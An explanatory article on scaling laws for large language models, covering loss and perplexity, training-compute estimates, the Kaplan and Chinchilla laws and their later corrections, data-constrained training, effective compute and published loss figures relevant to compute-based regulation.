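# Scaling laws, sudden capability gains and the governance of large AI models

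## Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Since about 2020, researchers have known that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its developers make it larger, train it on more text and use more computation. The formulas that describe this fall are called scaling laws. A model's practical abilities develop less regularly, and some have appeared quite suddenly between one model size and the next. Several governments have passed laws with duties that apply only above a set amount of training computation. The main quantities involved are the number of parameters in a model, the number of tokens it trains on, the computation used in training, and the error that remains at the end.

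### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card (a short technical description). For any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. It does this by turning the text into numbers and passing them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. Training sets their values, and the size of a model usually means the number of parameters, N.

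The parameters start out more or less random, and the first stage of training, called pretraining, makes them useful. The training software takes a batch of passages from a very large body of text and has the model predict each next token in them. It then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given the actual tokens more probability, and shifts all the parameters a little in the better direction, which completes one step. The number of tokens processed in training, D, is therefore the number of steps times the number of passages per batch times the number of tokens per passage.

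The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two Japanese models, gives the figures needed to check this. The smaller model was trained for 3,000,000 steps on batches of 512 passages, each 4,096 tokens long, for a total of 6.3 trillion tokens. Another 500,000 steps, with batches of 2,048 passages and a greater emphasis on mathematics and computer code, added 4.2 trillion. D for this model is therefore about 10.5 trillion.

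D counts the tokens a model processes, so a passage processed twice counts twice. The count also depends on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another open model, gives the size of its training text as about 12.5 trillion tokens "measured with the Motif tokenizer". Developers compare tokenizers by the average number of bytes of text per token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer whose advantage on this measure is greatest in Korean, which its developers deliberately over-represented when they built it. The same Korean book would be fewer tokens for that model than for most others.

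A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add those habits in later stages called post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one method. The developers first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist learned from high-quality examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. A single model then learned to match the specialists' output. Post-training changes the model's parameters and can change its behaviour a great deal. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model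 access it.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of prediction error is the loss. Suppose a model predicts a text one token at a time and gives the three tokens that actually appear probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. Their average, about 0.77, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, while one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

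Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15. The model's average uncertainty on these three tokens was equivalent to a choice among about 2.15 equally likely options. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, and the cube root of 1/0.1 gives the same perplexity. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

*Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026) describes a miniature of Moonshot AI's design with 19.8 million parameters, trained on system documentation and source code. Before training, its loss was 6.27, close to the 6.24 that a model would get by chance if it gave each of 512 tokens equal probability. After 3,000 steps, the loss was 0.84. Perplexity had fallen from about 530 equally likely options to 2.3.

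Rots took that measurement on held-out text, meaning documents kept out of the training set, which is the normal practice. A model with enough parameters can store passages from its training text, so its loss on those passages could approach zero even if it predicts new text poorly. Keeping the test documents themselves out of training is not quite enough, because the same licence text or news story may appear on thousands of web pages. Rots therefore grouped near-identical documents and made sure that no test document shared a group with a training document.

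Even on held-out text, two loss figures are comparable only if the tokenizer and the test text are the same. Two models might give a 24-byte sentence the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 6. If the first model's tokenizer splits the sentence into four tokens, its loss per token is 1.5. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into six, its loss per token is 1.0, although it predicts the sentence no better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, since both models then have a loss of 0.25 per byte. No such conversion exists for differences in the test text. Computer code is full of fixed patterns and tends to be easier to predict than a novel, so a loss of 0.84 on code and documentation cannot be compared with a loss on fiction. When OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026, it measured them all on held-out code, so the figures can reasonably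 be compared with one another but are a poor basis for comparison with other developers' models.

### Training compute

Training compute, C, is the total amount of arithmetic done in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate for pretraining is

C = 6ND

or six operations for every parameter and every token. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which is four.

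GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second without pause would take about ten years to do this computation.

The formula needs one adjustment for most of the large models of 2026. A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead contains many blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. For such a model, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and the total can be many times larger. The two LLM-jp models were both trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. The dense one has 8.6 billion parameters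 and took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The other has 32 billion parameters, but only 3.8 billion are active for each token, so it took less than half as much compute, about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND formula is an estimate that omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted part grows with the length of the passages. The formula also excludes post-training, failed runs and the smaller experiments that precede a large run.

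### Power laws

Scaling laws relate these quantities to the loss, usually through a power law. A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = a·x⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On a logarithmic axis, each equal distance multiplies the value by a fixed factor, such as ten, instead of adding a fixed amount. If the points on a chart fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, the relation is a power law.

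With b = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. The curve appears to level off on ordinary axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so one can extend it to estimate the next point. At this slope, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

### Growth since 2019

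Researchers can study such lines because models have grown across such a wide range of sizes. The table starts with three dense models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rest are large open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download. Their figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *GLM-5 Scales Up* (a news item on a model by the Chinese company Z.ai), and the DeepSeek and Moonshot AI documents. The last column gives 6ND, using active parameters for N.

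| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | about 10 billion, passes unknown | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
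| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not on the model card | – |

The GPT-2 entry is a rough estimate. OpenAI reported 40 gigabytes of training text, which is around 10 billion tokens at four bytes per token, but did not report how many passes over the text it used in training.

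Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, most of the growth was in data. Parameters a little more than doubled while tokens rose 52-fold, raising compute about 120-fold. In later models, compute no longer rises consistently with total parameters. Trinity Large has almost the same total number of parameters as the Llama model and was trained on slightly more text, yet it took about a twenty-ninth of the compute because it uses only 13 billion of its parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many total parameters as the Llama model and took about a quarter of the compute. A model's "size" can now mean its total parameters or the number it uses per token, which were the same for GPT-3 in 2020.

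Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world at its release, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that the largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and has 32 billion active parameters. If K3 had been trained on only that many tokens, its pretraining would have used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, K3's design reaches the same loss on held-out text as K2's with about two-fifths of the compute. C measures only the amount of compute used in training, and better methods reach a lower loss with the same amount.

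Regulators are interested in these numbers because they are available before a model is trained. A developer chooses N and D before pretraining begins, and C follows by multiplication. The developer also has to buy or rent enough chips to supply that compute, which takes time and leaves a record in contracts. The model's capabilities are measured by testing it after pretraining, and post-training may then change them. A rule based on compute can therefore take effect while a model is still being planned, which is much of the appeal of the legal thresholds now in force. But applying such a rule requires someone to know N and D. *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists the training tokens of Grok-1 as "undisclosed". xAI released the model's parameters to the public in 2024, so anyone can count them, but without D an outsider cannot work out C.

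## How loss falls as models and datasets grow

### The first power laws

In January 2020, OpenAI published the scaling laws that influenced the size of GPT-3. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured how the loss on held-out text depended on parameters, tokens and compute, keeping the other quantities large enough in each case not to limit the model. On logarithmic axes, each set of points lay close to a straight line.

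For parameters, the line is

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

Each doubling of the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whether a model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The exponents for tokens and compute are similar.

| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
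|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute (C), split in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The shape of a model affected its loss much less than its size did. Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent.

They also worked out how a developer should spend a growing compute budget. They estimated that the best model size N grows as compute C to the power 0.73, and the best dataset size D as C to the power 0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit this advice. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, and none trained on more than about 300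 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3.

### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to think that these models were too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

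L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable; many different words could follow "She opened the". The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The term B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, for a limited number of steps.

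Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. The table shows the formula's results for both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
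| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/Nᵃ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| B/Dᵇ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. By the formula, even a model with unlimited parameters would have reached a loss no lower than 1.94 on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the same loss Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters and more text.

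This small difference of 0.05 or 0.06 showed up clearly when DeepMind tested the two models. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of The Pile, a varied public collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the question-answering results than on the losses, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages.

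The formula also predicts a limit to how much extra text can help a small model. With one billion parameters, the second term is 0.35, so the loss would stay above 2.04 however much text the model read. To find the cause, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Their measurements suggest that in a small model, updates from common text overwrite what the model has learned from a few rare examples. They caution that the power law may not hold with unlimited data, so the figure of 2.04 is an extrapolation.

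### Splitting a compute budget

The formula leads directly to a best split between N and D. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and the training text 1% shorter, which leaves 6ND unchanged. The parameter term then shrinks by about 0.34% of its value, and the data term grows by about 0.28% of its value. If the first change is bigger, the loss falls and the developer should continue in that direction. The best split is the point where the two changes cancel:

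a·A/Nᵃ = b·B/Dᵇ

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so moving compute from parameters to text would have lowered the loss. To find the best N for any budget, replace D with C/(6N) and solve:

N = G·(C/6)ᵖ and D = (1/G)·(C/6)¹⁻ᵖ

Here p = b/(a + b) and G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a + b)). If a and b were equal, p would be 0.5, and a developer with four times the compute would double both the parameters and the tokens. The fitted constants give p = 0.46.

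Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated p in two ways that do not depend on the formula. In one, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. These methods gave estimates of 0.50 and 0.49, which imply a roughly constant ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. A model the size of GPT-3 would need about 3.7 trillion tokens, roughly twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

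DeepMind tested the two scaling laws against each other at a compute budget of 10²¹ FLOP. The optimal model size for this budget was 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.9 billion under Hoffmann's newer one. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss, which supported Hoffmann's law.

### Why the two papers disagreed

The two estimates of the same exponent, 0.73 and 0.50, could not both be right. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and lower it towards the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs stopped before the learning rate had come down.

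Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for N after each step on one of their two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| Recreation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
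| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Choosing batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The recreation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size lowered it. Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected as the cause of the discrepancy, made little difference, and the final setup reached their exponent without lowering the learning rate.

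The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their totals. It accounts for a small share of the compute in a large model, but about 90% in the smallest models that Porian and colleagues trained. The second correction is to the warmup, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training length for many small models. Those models needed extra text just to finish the warmup, so the data requirement looked too high at small scale and seemed to grow too slowly as scale increased.

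Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's parameter count, N, excluded embeddings, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large part of any very small model. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate results for models of Kaplan's sizes, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. When they trained five real models with up to 4.6 million parameters, they found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Porian and colleagues attribute less of the gap to counting, but both accounts trace the error to small models and support an exponent near 0.5 for large ones.

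### The corrected constants

The 2022 paper's three methods gave similar exponents but inconsistent results at large compute budgets, where small differences in an exponent have large effects. At Chinchilla's scale, the constants of the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated this at the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. Their refit gave

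L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

Besiroglu and colleagues identified two mistakes in the paper. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement look very small, so the program searching for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop explains the paper's implausibly narrow range for p, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that so much precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Second, the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

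With the new constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. For Chinchilla, the two sides of the balance condition are both about 0.028. The best split of Chinchilla's compute budget is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind used. The refit confirmed the paper's practical advice but changed most of the constants that people had been quoting.

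This split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, so many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter. The dense LLM-jp model, for example, trained on about 1,200 tokens per parameter, with compute close to Chinchilla's. It is one-eighth the size of Chinchilla, and the refitted formula puts its loss at about 2.02, which is 0.05 above Chinchilla's. The comparison is rough because the formula's constants were fitted to models that used DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

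### Forecasting the loss of GPT-4

Fitting a curve to many small training runs is useful mainly because it can replace guesswork about a large one. The best-known public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted their losses with a power law in compute plus a constant floor, and extended the curve to predict GPT-4's loss. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training set.

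OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using no partial results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the forecast. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a similar forecast of scores on some coding problems, based on models closer to GPT-4 in compute.

This is strong evidence that loss can be predictable across four orders of magnitude, but it comes from a single run, and OpenAI published neither the fitted constants nor the amount of compute. The forecast also depended on keeping the training recipe fixed. OpenAI had worked hard on training methods that behave the same way at every size, and a curve fitted to one recipe does not predict the loss from a better one.

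### When fresh text runs out

Hoffmann's formula assumes that a model trains on every token once. In practice, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, developers often make several full passes, called epochs, over the same text. Even Chinchilla's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times. Repetition is likely to become more common, because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the amount of web text grows by about 3%.

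Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what a repeated token is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and an identical model made one pass over 178 billion. The loss of the first was only 0.5% higher. To describe the results, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

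D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

If a model trains on U unique tokens and repeats them R times after the first pass, the data is worth about U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)) fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16. A developer with one trillion unique tokens could therefore never do better than one with 16 trillion fresh tokens, however much compute it used.

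Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on natural language. Relaxing the quality filters to get more text was less reliable, since filtering helped mainly on noisy datasets.

The effective-data formula implies that more epochs can never hurt, but its creators acknowledged that some models in their own experiments got worse after many passes. This is overfitting, in which a model increasingly memorizes its training text and becomes worse at predicting new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) studied the problem using models from 23 million to 361 million parameters, each trained for between 1 and 16 epochs. They compared every repeated run with a matching run on fresh text, and many of them also with a single pass over the same text. About a quarter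 of the runs compared with a single pass ended with a higher loss than that pass, which no version of the effective-data formula can produce. Adding a penalty that grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the number of unique tokens per parameter cut the typical fitting error from 13% to 3%.

In these experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models with 300 per parameter. On the same one billion tokens, the best number of epochs was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and about 4 for one with 2 billion, but the best number hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew along with the model. This difference explains why earlier studies disagreed on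 whether large models cope worse with repetition. Repeating one portion of the text many times before moving on to the next did much more damage than spreading the repeats out.

Chai and Xiong held their training recipe fixed, but other work suggests that changing the recipe can avoid much of the damage. Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero and discourages a model from memorizing its training text, to about 30 times the usual strength. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve approached a limit of 3.43.

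Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked even better. Together, three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that the curve predicted for a single model of unlimited size. When Kim and colleagues combined all their methods, they estimated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the result. Running several models takes more computation than running one, but they trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

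A second approach is to hide part of the text from the model. Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly masked tokens, so they have different tokens to predict each time they see the same passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the effective-data formula to compare them with ordinary next-token models, and found that diffusion models do better when training data is limited. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) added random masking to ordinary models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

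All these experiments used small models, and the largest savings came from a dataset tens of thousands of times smaller than those used to train the open-weight models of 2026. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the savings will persist with more text. If they do, a shortage of text will slow the fall in loss less than the 2023 formula implies.

### Where the exponents come from

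For several years, researchers only measured the exponents. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived one of them from two properties of the text. This exponent describes how loss falls with more data when neither parameters nor compute is the limit.

The first property is how much context helps. Knowing the previous ten tokens makes the next token easier to predict than knowing only the previous two, but each additional token helps less. With n previous tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n to the power −γ. The second property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n positions apart, it falls as n to the power −β.

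A model can only learn to use a token n places back if the link at that distance stands out from the noise in the training text. With D tokens of text, the noise is proportional to 1/√D. Setting the link equal to the noise shows that the usable distance grows as D to the power 1/(2β). Putting this distance into the first relation shows that the excess loss falls as D to the power −γ/(2β). More training text therefore lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use tokens further back. The argument assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within this distance well, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect of deep networks but not of shallow ones.

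The researchers measured γ and β in two collections of text and then trained models similar to GPT-2 and Llama from scratch. For TinyStories, a set of simple stories generated by AI, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88. These give a predicted exponent of 0.185, which means that doubling the training text removes about 12% of the excess loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The measured loss curves agreed with both predictions within the margin of error, without any constants adjusted to make them fit.

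The usable distance in these tests was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether their account holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The account also does not explain the exponent for parameters. But it gives a reason why different texts should have different exponents, and so why constants measured on one dataset may not apply to another.

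### Extrapolation, data quality and the unknown floor

Hoffmann and colleagues saw an early sign that their formula might fail at large scale. At high compute budgets, the best model size grew slightly more slowly than it would under a pure power law, so they warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. They had only two comparable large training runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, to check the formula against.

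Part of the difficulty may be the form of the equation. Hoffmann's version has separate terms for parameters and data, so extra text removes the same amount of loss from a small model as from a large one. Kaplan's combined equation puts N and D inside a single bracket, so the effect of each depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with a coupled one on published collections of training runs. When both were fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts, their errors on distant runs were similar, at 2.5 for the Chinchilla form and 2.3 for the coupled form. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, the errors were 9.8 and 1.6. A developer who has only a narrow set of small runs may therefore get a poor forecast from a formula that fits those runs well.

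D also doesn't reflect the quality of the text, since a token of spam adds as much to it as a token from a textbook. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work from DeepSeek in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on code and found that the best model size grew slightly faster with compute than it did on web text. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when it is repeated in training. A developer who changes the mixture of training text therefore has to fit the constants again.

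The least certain constant is E, the floor on the loss. Kaplan's laws have no floor, although their paper noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero. The floor was 1.69 in Hoffmann's fit and 1.82 in the refit, which had a standard error of 0.03. Nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to either value on that text, so both figures come from extending a curve well beyond the data. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, all on the same 200 million tokens, the limit was 3.43 for a single model with strong weight decay and 3.27 for a large group of models with better settings. Those limits include the extra loss from having little text, so they are not estimates of E itself, but they show that the limit of a fitted curve can depend on the training method as much as on the language.

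The choice of floor has little effect on forecasts close to the data. For Chinchilla, the losses predicted by the original and refitted constants differ by less than 0.04. For a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.75 and the refitted ones give 1.84. The floor also affects how much progress to expect from more compute. Under Kaplan's law, which has no floor, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by 11%. Under the refitted formula, the same increase would lower the total loss by less than 3%, which is about a third of the loss above the floor.

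## Why loss has fallen faster since early 2026

A scaling law describes how loss changes when a developer makes a model larger or trains it for longer without changing the training method. But developers keep changing the method, and a better one lowers the loss even if N, D and C stay the same. Cleaner text or an optimizer that gets more out of each training step can do this. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published the losses of their models over several years. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's probably fell faster too, though less clearly. The causes are still in dispute.

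### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It then extends the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model's performance. The 2026 methods are therefore about 3.3 times as efficient. The newer model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by this gain, is 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 terms.

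Effective compute can replace C in a scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, cutting the loss by 10% requires (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times as much effective compute. Each further 10% cut requires another factor of 8.2 but removes less loss. Starting from a loss of 1.00, the first cut removes 0.10 and the second 0.09, and together they require about 68 times the original effective compute.

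With steady growth in compute, the loss therefore falls more slowly over time. If compute grows fourfold each year and nothing else changes, the loss falls by 6.7% a year under this law. A loss of 0.90 would fall by 0.060 in the first year and 0.056 in the second, and a floor on the loss would make later falls smaller still. The loss can fall faster than before only if the growth of effective compute speeds up.

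### The yearly gain from better methods

Patel and Han measured how much openly published methods improved between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year they took one training recipe and one public collection of text, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, an average improvement of 1.9 times a year.

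The largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly four million times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Patel and Han think the quality of text may matter less for large models, which have room to store both useful and useless material. They also think their method undervalues better recipes, because much of the work on recipes went into making large runs possible. Without it, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models grow.

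There is less public evidence for 2025 and 2026. Kimi K3's design reaches the same loss as K2's with about two-fifths of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain in roughly a year. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, but the companies have not published data to support any such figure.

These estimates are hard to compare because some methods help much more at large scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design and then trains with far more compute will credit the whole fourfold gain to the method, although most of it appeared only because compute grew. The distinction affects forecasts of how fast AI would progress if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Some researchers argue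 that progress would then be slower than the historical gains imply.

To correct for this, Davidson suggests training the new method with the old amount of compute. In the first example, the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP might match the 2025 methods with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain would be 2.5 instead of 3.3. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which is too short a time for training runs to grow much, and so expects the correction to be small in practice.

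### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where the company stood. The figures are for base models, meaning models after pretraining and before post-training, and OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out code from its codebase.

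The table gives some of the values, as reported by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
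| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

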